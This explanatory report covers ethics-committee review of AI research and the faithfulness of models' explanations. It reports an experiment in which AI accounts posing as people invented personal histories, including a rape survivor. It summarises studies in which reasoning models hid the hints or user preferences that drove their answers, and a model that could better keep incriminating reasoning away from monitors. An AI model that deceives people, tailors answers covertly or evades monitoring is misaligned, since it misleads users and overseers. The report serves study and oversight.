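A rule against invented personal histories, or a sample of the model's replies, would have helped more than the model's reasons for inventing a rape victim. The researchers say they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, so someone saw what the fake survivor had written and approved it. The failure was in their standard for what counted as harmless, which an ethics committee can ask to see in writing.

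The committee could also have asked to see the models' prompts. 404 Media reports that the prompt for guessing people's traits included the statement that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". This was false, and a committee member could have seen that without knowing anything about AI.

A pilot study gives the committee an error rate, provided that it tests the replies people will actually receive. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's drafts contain an invented personal history. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts does is

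1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

If the judge model tends to pick replies with such stories, up to 56 per cent of the winning replies could contain one. A committee that saw a random sample of drafts would expect 5 per cent.

If researchers check 500 winning replies in a pilot and find no invented histories, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent (3/500), by a standard 95 per cent estimate. At that rate, roughly ten of the 1,700 or so comments that the moderators counted in the Zurich experiment could have contained one. Researchers would therefore still need someone to check each reply against a written rule or, if the model replies too fast for that, to stop the conversation quickly. A study of people in crisis might need both, with a clinician on hand.

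### Experiments that an AI system designs and runs

An AI system can also choose the question and recruit the participants. *Virtuous Machines* (2025) describes a system that designed psychology studies of visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images, and collected data online from 288 people. If a system like this finishes its plan before anyone takes part, a committee can review the tasks, instructions, payment and data storage much as it would for a human psychologist's study. The system's reasons for choosing one hypothesis over another matter little if participants only compare shapes on a screen. They would matter more if the tasks were distressing, because the committee would then have to decide whether the question was worth the distress.

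The committee has a harder job if the system can rewrite its plan during the study. The system might respond to dull early results by making a task longer or adding a question about mental illness. A person who did that without permission would break the Common Rule. The people who run the system can prevent such changes by locking the approved plan in separate software, so that no change takes effect until the committee approves it. They presumably remain responsible for the study, since the rule describes an investigator as a "professional or student", and the system is neither.

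### What lies outside review

Much AI research never reaches such a committee. A team that trains a network on bacteria and molecules, as the halicin researchers did, has no human subjects until someone wants to give the drug to people. Also, the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so an experiment that a company funds on its own users may fall outside it unless the FDA or another authority regulates the work.

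Research on existing data is often exempt or outside the definition, as with the hospital records without names. Research on publicly available information is exempt even if the information identifies people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that relatively few researchers who use Reddit data ask for ethics approval. In a 2021 review, only 13.9 per cent of the studies mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". The moderators in the Zurich case preferred research on existing data. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of their forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed.

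People whose data researchers reuse in this way may still object. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, note that most consent forms for clinical research cover later uses of data, but few if any are likely to mention training AI. They think some participants would be upset to learn that their data was used for this, especially if a private company profits. They want committees to consider telling new participants and letting them opt out where possible. Opting out is easier before training, because nobody can readily remove one person's influence from a model's parameters afterwards.

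Even when a study needs approval, the Common Rule limits what the committee may consider. The committee should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. A committee reviewing the alcohol study can consider whether a list might leak, but not whether insurers might later build similar models. Resnik and colleagues argue that this restricts committees too much, because research can affect whole communities. Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that committees may interpret the limit differently, and it could keep them from considering unfair effects that AI systems tend to perpetuate.

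There is a reasonable case for the limit. A committee can have as few as five members, who may understand consent forms well but know little about insurance markets or election propaganda. If they could reject a study because someone might misuse its findings, they could block research on almost any controversial subject, including research that warns people about that misuse. The Zurich researchers, for example, said their aim was partly to show how easily hidden AI accounts could sway opinion. Rahimzadeh and colleagues suggest that investigators describe the risks to society when they plan a project, identify the groups most likely to suffer, and commit to reducing the harm. Funders could ask for this before they pay for the work, while the design can still be changed.

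The limit does not cover every harm to a community. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, feared that r/changemyview users would stop trusting that they were arguing with people. That damage would come from the experiment itself, not from anyone applying its findings later. But the Common Rule requires committees to weigh risks to "subjects", and most of the forum's 3.8 million users never exchanged comments with the bots. To protect them, a committee would have had to interpret a rule about individual participants as including them, or ask the moderators, as Hurst would have done.

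## How ethics committees handle opaque methods

Guidance for ethics committees mostly treats explanations of a model's output as one consideration among many. It gives more space to how well researchers have tested the model, who checks its output and where participants' data go. Committee members and staff say many committees would struggle to judge researchers' answers on these points, but much of the difficulty comes from shortages of money, staff and training rather than from the models' opacity.

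### The MRCT Center framework

The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) is a detailed guide for US committees. The center, based at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, wrote it with the company WCG and a task force of outside specialists. The task force included Alex John London, who argues that doctors should judge medical AI mainly by testing it, and Kelly FitzGerald, who doubts that explainability is always necessary.

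A committee starts by asking whether the project is research, whether it involves human participants, and whether the AI system will affect their treatment or only help run the study, for example by transcribing interviews. It then asks what the researchers know about the algorithm, whether anyone has analysed the risks, whether the study is exempt from review, and whether the risk is more than minimal. If the protocol has too little detail about the algorithm, the committee should ask about its stage of development, its intended use and the evidence that it works. The MRCT Center warns that complete information may be unavailable for a proprietary algorithm.

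The next questions depend on the AI system's stage of development. The table applies the three stages to a hypothetical model for detecting diabetic eye disease.

| Stage | What happens in the example | Main questions for the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers train the model on old photographs of patients' retinas | Where did the photographs come from, did the patients agree to this use, and could anyone identify them? |
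| Translation | The model reads new patients' photographs, but specialists examine everyone and ignore its output | What is the model for, how often is it wrong, and do the test patients resemble the people it will serve? |
| Deployment | The model decides which patients see a specialist | Who checks its output, can it change during the study, and does it count as a medical device? |

The framework also has 28 numbered ethics questions under six headings: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and consent. Only one is about how far people can explain, understand and interpret the model's decisions. The MRCT Center tells committees to check whether a protocol includes methods for explaining the model, particularly if the output may influence someone's care. However, it sets no minimum standard and doesn't advise committees on what to do if the model can hardly be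 explained. One committee might refuse such a study while another asks for more testing.

A missing explanation more clearly affects whether the FDA regulates the software. Under an FDA test that the MRCT Center quotes, software that supports medical decisions does not count as a device if it meets four criteria. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which an opaque dosing model would probably fail. The eye disease model would fail the test even with an explanation, because another criterion excludes software that analyses medical images. If a model fails, the researchers might need the FDA's permission to run the trial, as well as the committee's.

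### Matching scrutiny to stage and use

The MRCT Center took its three stages from a 2024 preprint by Tamiko Eto and two colleagues. The published version, *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026), matches the review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. Eto and her colleagues argue that committees struggle with AI partly because it is developed iteratively, and partly because it shifts risk from individual participants to the larger populations affected by its decisions. Eto and one of her co-authors also served on the MRCT task force, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent support for reviewing projects in stages.

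The stages suit opaque methods well, because a model that only reads old photographs cannot cause anyone to lose their sight. The committee can concentrate on privacy and consider reliability once the researchers have measured it. The stages work less well for a model that keeps learning during a trial, since it is still in development while patients depend on it. The MRCT Center wants researchers to set limits in advance on how such a model can change, and to agree what drop in performance would send the study back to the committee or require a return to an earlier version of the model.

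Chuan Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, puts more weight on how researchers use the output. Huang, a radiology researcher at Emory University and an ethics reviewer since 2016, was advising study teams in a presentation that was not official Emory policy. He thinks an AI problem concerns the committee only if it affects participants and could change what the committee requires or decides. If a fixed model outlines brain tumours on old scans and nobody uses the results in care, its errors are mainly a scientific matter. A similar error rate could be dangerous in a chatbot that gives participants unscripted advice about a cancer diagnosis.

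Emory's screening form has eight items on AI, none of which covers why the model produces its outputs. Researchers state whether they are using advanced AI, whether the model adapts during the study, and whether several institutions will train it. They also state whether they will keep the trained model, train it on identifiable health information, return its outputs to anyone, use it in decisions that affect participants, or share anything outside the team.

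Half of these items are about what happens to data. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that committees relying on data protection law may reduce ethical questions about AI to narrower ones about managing data. Emory's form partly avoids this by including questions about decisions and outputs.

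The ethics committee that approved Sakana AI's peer review experiment also had to consider how an opaque system would affect people, in this case the reviewers. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, reviewers could opt out of reviewing any paper that an AI system might have written. The committee could ensure they had this option without knowing why the system chose its research ideas.

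European ethics committees have plenty of general principles but less practical help. Kerasidou and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does not directly cover scientific research, and that the UK government has so far preferred voluntary guidelines and existing regulators. They add that most AI guidelines concern the development and use of AI systems rather than research ethics. The EU's scheme for appraising research ethics lists concerns about AI, but Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) point out in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* that it lacks guidance on how to evaluate applicants' answers.

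### Evidence on what committees can do

The most direct evidence comes from Tanzania. Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, interviewed 15 members and ten office heads from ten of the country's 17 registered health research committees between October 2023 and June 2024. Only one of the 15 members was an information technologist.

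Many of the problems had little to do with AI. Committees could not always afford to pay members for attending meetings, and one member said that some protocols waited two to three months for review. AI studies added to the work because staff had to find outside reviewers and arrange extra meetings. One head of office said that staff could check that the forms were complete but could not assess an algorithm's fairness or bias. Another called monitoring after approval "nearly impossible".

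These are people's own accounts of their difficulties. Haule and colleagues did not test the members' knowledge or examine their decisions, and they chose some interviewees for convenience. They also print several quotations in two different wordings, so the interviews are a better guide to what people found hard than to their exact words.

Applicants complain about committees too. Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, interviewed 11 researchers and ten innovators who work on health AI in 13 countries. One said that review boards seemed to be "trying to be too safe", and others found it hard to explain their models to committees. Baka and colleagues recruited developers, not ethics reviewers, and applicants want quick approval, so the interviews can't show whether the committees were too cautious. Some interviewees admitted that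 they lacked training in AI ethics, and a committee will find it hard to judge a study if its researchers don't know which risks to describe.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young et al., 2025) covers 38 studies of ethics committees around the world. Only a minority of the studies found that committees' overall range of expertise was too narrow. Gaps were more common in fields that members knew less well, including data science. The reviewers searched for studies in February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so these gaps predate current AI systems, but the review can't show how much worse they have become.

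The University of Oxford's central ethics committee and a research network held a half-day workshop in March 2024. Kerasidou and colleagues, who all took part, report that participants generally agreed that existing principles and procedures were a good basis for reviewing AI research. Participants saw autonomous, opaque systems as a possible exception, because it may be unclear who is responsible for a result that the researchers don't understand. Some replied that researchers accept this responsibility when they choose to use such a system, a view close to Uwe Peters's. Participants also feared that committees would treat every AI study as high-risk, even one that used AI only to help turn its findings into art.

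### What teaching can fix

A committee can distinguish a lack of training from opacity by asking whether even the best-informed expert could answer its question. Researchers can find out by testing how often the model misses the disease in patients over 70, and committee members can learn to request and interpret those results. But there may be no one, including the people who built the model, who can explain why it cleared a particular patient, and in that case more training for the committee won't help.

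By this test, many of the problems the Tanzanian interviewees described can be fixed. A trained member could ask for a model's error rates in different groups, which would reveal many kinds of bias without an explanation of how the model works. The committees also lacked software for checking datasets, and getting it requires money. If a company keeps its test results secret, the committee can make disclosure a condition of approval. When no expert could answer the question, the committee should ask for more tests, a narrower use or a person to check the output instead of looking for a better expert.

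Aucouturier and Grinbaum designed a three-hour course for committee members and ran it in France and South Africa. The course starts with an hour's introduction to AI, followed by an hour in which groups review invented projects with a checklist, and ends with a discussion. One of the checklist's eight parts covers explainability and reproducibility. In one project, researchers use AI to predict how viruses might mutate so that they can design drugs. Aucouturier and Grinbaum consider the lack of explanation a significant concern, but their top concern is that someone could use the predictions to make a biological weapon, a risk that members taught only to distrust opaque methods might miss.

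Aucouturier and Grinbaum report that trainees found a detailed checklist well suited to a technical and changing subject, but give no test scores from before and after the course. They also warn that a completed checklist can give the false impression that a project has no ethical problems.

*Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge*, a study of general ethics teaching in Nepal, shows why such tests are worth doing. After the course, 21.1 per cent of participating committee members still did not fully understand their duty to protect research participants' confidentiality, and scores fell on a question about whether research with minimal risk needs approval. Members can finish a course without learning such basic points, so a university should not assume that three hours on AI will be enough.

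### Outside experts and specialist panels

A committee can also bring in expertise for the studies that need it. Under the arrangement Huang describes, an AI specialist usually joins the review if participants talk to a chatbot without a fixed script, or if a model influences decisions such as diagnosis or eligibility. The same applies if an AI system can act on its own in ways that could affect participants, or if researchers plan to distribute a model that might reveal the personal information used to train it. A study that applies a fixed model to old, anonymous data usually doesn't need a specialist. This saves time, but the regular staff still need some training to recognise the difficult cases from the form.

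Tumilty and colleagues found evidence that outside experts help, but little evidence of how often committees use them. Some of the studies they reviewed found that scientific members dominated discussions, and that lay members tended to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest. An AI expert could dominate even more if nobody else on the committee can question the technical advice. Huang limits this by having the specialist give focused advice and leaving the decision to the committee. The specialist can judge whether a model was tested adequately, but the whole committee should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

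Oxford is setting up a specialist panel to advise the several committees that review its research. The workshop recommended that the panel include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and ethicists. The university is also creating a register of AI studies, which could help it notice when different committees treat similar projects differently.

Sharing a panel makes financial sense because some committees have small budgets. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 report in which annual budgets for ethics committees ranged from about $295,000 to $2.5 million. A specialist costing $150,000 a year would take up about half of the smallest budget but 6 per cent of the largest.

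### Approval in stages, with monitoring

Under staged approval, a committee allows researchers to test a model before anyone's care depends on it, and keeps checking it afterwards. In the eye disease example, suppose 3 per cent of patients have sight-threatening disease. If specialists examine 2,000 patients at the translation stage, they will find about 60 cases. If the model detects 48 of them, its detection rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The committee can decide whether that is good enough before it approves using the model to decide who sees a specialist.

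After deployment, the committee could require specialists to examine 500 randomly chosen patients a month, whatever the model's output. They would find about 15 cases, and the model should miss about three of them. The committee could also require the researchers to report back in any month when the model misses seven or more. If the model still misses 20 per cent of cases, chance alone will trigger a report in about 2 per cent of months.

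But if an update doubles the share of missed cases to 40 per cent, the chance of seeing seven or more misses in a given month is only about 39 per cent. The chance that three monthly checks in a row will fail to raise the alarm is

(1 − 0.39)³ ≈ 0.23.

Patients could therefore go blind even if the monitoring plan works as the committee intended. The researchers could notice the change sooner by examining more patients, but this would take up the specialists' time that the model was meant to save.

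Oxford's workshop recommended a trial of "rolling review" for projects that researchers expect to change a lot, and the university is considering whether this would be useful. It might be able to do this through its existing system of amendments and annual reports. The Tanzanian committees would find rolling review much harder to run. A committee that lacks the resources for regular monitoring could approve only *locked* models, which do not change during a study, and require a new application for each update. The committee would have fewer changes to follow, although a locked model can still become less accurate if the patients or the cameras change.

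### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Staged approval does not remove the Common Rule's limit on considering the long-range effects of research. In 2021, Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi, David Magnus and colleagues at Stanford University described one way around that limit. Under their Ethics and Society Review, researchers who apply to participating funding programmes write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines responds, and the researchers may have to revise the statement. They cannot receive the money until they complete the process.

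Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the panel's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme at Stanford. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to submit future projects to the panel, and 58 per cent felt that the process had influenced the design of their research. The survey was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure was 37 to 77 per cent. The researchers also had to satisfy the panel to get their grants, which may have affected their answers. It would take much longer to find out whether the changes they reported prevented any harm.

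The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. It could discuss all of these without knowing why a model gave a particular output. The main drawbacks are the time the process takes from academics and some delay to grants. The process depends on a funder's cooperation, so it would not cover a company that pays for its own experiments. Participants in the Oxford workshop thought that funders might be better placed than ethics committees to consider some of the wider effects of research.

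### AI in the committee's own work

Some researchers want to ease the pressure on committees by using AI in ethics review. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, propose training a language model on ethics literature and then on a particular committee's policies, correspondence and past decisions. The model would screen applications for missing information, draft preliminary reviews, compare proposed decisions with earlier ones and answer members' questions. People would still make the final decisions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope the system would reduce delays and make committees more consistent, but they present no trial of it and call for pilot studies.

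Existing AI tools for research ethics give limited reason for confidence. Hosseini and colleagues describe a preliminary review of 42 AI applications that offer to help researchers prepare ethics submissions. Only four were trained specifically for this, one of them on a single consent form. Only five could describe what an ethics committee does, the types of research it reviews and the standard requirements for consent. In another study, researchers gave three chatbots ten ethics cases. The chatbots identified vulnerable groups and conflicts of interest, but assessed risk incompletely or inconsistently. Both studies tested general or lightly adapted tools, so a system trained for one committee might do better.

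Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that people can check a newer model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, though they accept that important questions about transparency remain even then. But the MRCT Center warns that this text may not be a faithful or complete account of how the model reached its answer. Jiehao Joel Seah contributed to both documents.

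A committee that uses such a tool to review research on an opaque model must deal with two opaque systems. As with AI reviewers at journals, members can check a specific objection it raises against the documents, but not a report that finds nothing wrong. The tool's preliminary judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks is even harder to check, and may influence members before they have thought about the study themselves.

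Suppose that members working alone catch 70 per cent of serious problems, and a tool catches 60 per cent. If they miss problems independently of each other, together they will miss

0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12,

or 12 per cent. If members come to rely on the tool and catch only 50 per cent themselves, the combined figure rises to 20 per cent, which is still better than the 30 per cent they missed without it. Their own rate would have to fall below 25 per cent before the tool made the review worse.

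That assumption is probably too optimistic. A model trained on a committee's past decisions is likely to recognise familiar problems, such as a missing privacy statement, and to miss the ones that members missed. If it catches only problems that members would have caught anyway, it adds no protection, and it reduces protection if members become less careful. Past decisions are also a poor guide to new and opaque methods, because the committee will have reviewed few studies that use them.

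Privacy is another concern. Ethics applications can contain details that researchers would never publish, such as the name of a participating tribal community, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that a commercial service might store these details or use them for training. A committee can instead run a model on its own institution's computers, but the cost of equipment and technical staff may cancel out the savings.

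Hosseini and colleagues want people to make every final decision because ethics review involves value judgments. That rule offers little protection if members approve whatever the tool recommends. A committee could ask members to write down their concerns before they see the tool's report. It could also plant problems in old applications, much as Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, and compare how many its members find with and without the tool.

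## Whether explanations given afterwards are the real reasons

A language model will explain almost any result on request, including an ethics review it has just drafted. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still be sensible, well written and correct about the subject, so careful reading may not expose it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

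Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When asked how it had found that 36 + 59 = 95, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Anthropic's researchers traced the activity inside the model during the sum and found two calculations running in parallel. One produced a rough size for the answer, around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which must be 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither calculation carries a 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such a guide.

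The school method confirms that the answer is 95, so the explanation justifies the answer even though it misdescribes how the model reached it. The misdescription matters when the model gets an answer wrong. If its rough estimate had been 101, the model would have answered 105, the nearest number ending in 5, and anyone who believed the explanation would look for a carrying mistake that the model never made.

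On harder problems, the explanation may describe a calculation that the model didn't do. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they included a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint. For example, if the hint is 4 and the last step is to multiply by 5, a model can give 0.8 as the result of the previous step. A reader who checks only the multiplication will find it correct.

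This kind of tracing takes a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words and captures only part of what the model computes. Most tests of faithfulness therefore compare what the model writes under different conditions, without examining its internal computation.

### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses the most common test, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
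2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint / all switches.

The test works because the hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so the researchers know it probably changed the answer. If the chain of thought contains only chemical reasons for C and no mention of the professor, it leaves out a real cause.

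Some switches to the hinted option may happen by chance. If a model changed 6 per cent of its answers at random, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, that would be 2 per cent of all runs. One of Young's models switched to the hinted option in 20.2 per cent of runs, so about a tenth of its switches could have nothing to do with the hint. An explanation of those switches that left out the hint would be accurate. Young used settings that reduce random variation, which should make this problem smaller.

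In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought, which did not acknowledge the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

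Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

Models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 per cent, and a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5 per cent. The last rate is a bad sign for AI scientist systems, which routinely read their own earlier drafts. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If research systems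 behave similarly, one that finds the expected answer in a published paper could present it as the result of its own reasoning.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for words connected with each hint, such as "professor", and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A word search is crude because it counts any mention, but a gap this large is a good reason to store the chain of thought with the other logs.

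### What counts as acknowledging a hint

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies judged acknowledgment differently, so the higher score does not show that the model had become more honest.

The way faithfulness is judged can change the result considerably. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, judged the same 10,276 switches in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4 per cent. The rate rose to 82.6 per cent when three language models judged the cases that the search had missed. It was 69.7 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

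The methods disagreed most when a professor had suggested the answer. The phrase search with three judges classified 97.3 per cent of chains of thought as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9 per cent as faithful. A chain of thought might begin "The professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argue for C, mentioning the professor but presenting the answer as independent work. The choice of method also changes which models look trustworthy. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another.

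*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold-standard measure of faithfulness when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning. Every published rate is therefore a proxy, and nobody can settle which method is right by comparing it with the truth.

Other tests don't need a hint. Some researchers cut a chain of thought short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have needed that text. Others look for contradictions, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes as one sign of unfaithful reasoning. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Something other than those arguments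 probably determined the answers. Models that write long chains of thought did better in that study but were still not entirely faithful.

### Hints inside files and emails

An AI scientist system gets much of its information from files, databases and searches rather than from its user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of information matters. They gave 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They added evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. The evidence was sometimes a plain summary and sometimes raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had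 to infer those views.

They then counted the answers that followed the user's preference without any statement in the chain of thought that the model was tailoring its answer. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those with such a statement, the unacknowledged share is

U = F(1 − V).

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those include the statement, U is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or one answer in five.

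For all 15 models, U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came through a tool. The models were also less likely to acknowledge tailoring when they had to infer the preference. Each question had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence.

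Asking for better explanations helped only some models. Instructions to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between tools and messages on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. A journal therefore can't count on getting honest explanations just by telling authors to prompt their systems for them.

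Gema and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect tailored answers. When it could read the chain of thought, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The chain of thought added at most 0.019 to the AUC when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came through a tool. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, gained slightly more in both cases. Neither result suggests that a reviewer would learn much about hidden influences from the chain of thought alone.

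These experiments concerned political, ethical and similar preferences, not laboratory results. But a research system could easily find an email in which its owners say what result they hope for, and the same tendencies could affect which data it excludes.

### A chain of thought that reveals less

*Monitorability* is a more practical standard than faithfulness. It means that someone reading the chain of thought can spot a particular kind of problem, even if the text leaves out much of what the model did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's model card describes "a substantial decrease" (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Much of the evidence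 comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often the model hides anything in ordinary research.

A reviewer can still follow up a problem that appears in Astra's chain of thought, but she should be less reassured when none appears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 research projects have a serious problem, and a model's chain of thought reveals the problem in 80 of them, with no false alarms. The other 920 projects will look clean, but 20 of them, or about 2 per cent, will have a problem. If a newer model's chain of thought reveals the problem in only 50, again with no false alarms, 950 projects will look clean and 50 of them, or about 5 per cent, will have a problem. The risk that a clean-looking project has a problem is then more than twice as high, even though the reviewer has read just as much text.

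### Heat maps and other outside explanations

Networks that read images or molecules usually write no chain of thought. Researchers often explain them from outside, with methods that study how the output depends on the input. A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over an image. In a basic version, the brightness of pixel i is

sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

where f is the network's score and xᵢ is the pixel's value. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. The mathematicians in the knot study used a similar quantity.

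Another method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs. If a model's average predicted risk is 10 per cent and a patient's is 30 per cent, SHAP might attribute 12 of the extra 20 points to her age and 8 to her blood pressure.

These methods can mislead even when they work as intended. Suppose a network marks a molecule as toxic if it contains either of two chemical groups, and one molecule contains both. Removing either group alone leaves the output unchanged, so a method that removes one group at a time will give both groups zero importance, even though the network marked the molecule as toxic only because of them.

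In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which exposed a more basic fault. According to Hatherley and colleagues, explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. An untrained network has learned nothing about birds, so a map of its reasons for identifying a bird should look meaningless. If the map still outlines the bird neatly, the outline must come more from the picture and the method than from anything the network learned. A reviewer who sees only the finished map can't tell whether it has this fault, but she can ask the authors to make the same map with an untrained copy of their network and show the two side by side.

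That check catches maps that don't depend on what the network learned, but a map that passes may still miss a mistake. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations may not reveal when a model relies on a misleading pattern that nobody already suspects, which is the kind of mistake a reviewer most needs help finding.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand, instead of black-box models that are explained afterwards. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched everything a model computed would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. She concludes that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also objects that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking." A map that highlights a shadow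 on a lung doesn't show whether the network responded to the shadow's size, its ragged edge or something else.

Suppose a short list of rules, meant to explain a network's answers, matches them for 9,500 of 10,000 patients. The rules give a different answer for the other 500, so they can't explain the network's answer there. Even where the answers match, the network may have reached them for different reasons. If the rules are accurate enough to trust, the hospital might as well use them instead of the network.

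Rudin's argument proves less than it seems to, because an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false. "The network's score falls sharply if this shadow is missing" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything else. But her advice to use a readable model is good wherever one performs as well as an opaque model, as Mignan and Broccardo's aftershock formula did. People can inspect a readable model directly, without having to trust an explanation produced by a second method.

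A reviewer can apply Rudin's advice by asking authors to compare their network with a simple, readable model. If the two do equally well, the authors should explain why they need the network. This won't help with every opaque system, because readable models sometimes struggle to match black boxes on complex tasks, and no one has a readable substitute for a language model that can write a research paper. Even then, a journal can ask for the system's analysis as a formula or short program that someone can check, instead of the system's description of what it did.

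### What doctors gain from explanations

Hatherley and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can help doctors make better decisions, even though the explanations only approximate a model's reasoning. They cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions with an AI system's help were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also had saliency maps. With the maps, the radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed.

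Like Peters, Hatherley and colleagues point out that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their judgments. The reply is again that people's mistakes are more familiar than those of models.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite less encouraging studies. People reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were genuine or empty. Explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept a system's output without checking it, and in some cases people and AI systems working together did worse with explanations than without them.

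The favourable result came from people who could check the explanation independently. A radiologist can look at the area the map highlights and decide whether it contains a lesion. If the map highlights a label in the corner of the image, she has reason to distrust the output. A journal reviewer may see only a few maps that the authors chose, and may know much less about what the network ought to use.

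Sensible maps should barely increase her confidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 networks are faulty because they rely on a misleading pattern, and the maps look sensible for 80 per cent of the faulty networks and 90 per cent of the sound ones. Among the 880 networks with sensible maps, 160 are faulty, or 18 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of all the networks. Among the 120 with strange maps, 40 are faulty, or 33 per cent, so a strange map is worth investigating.

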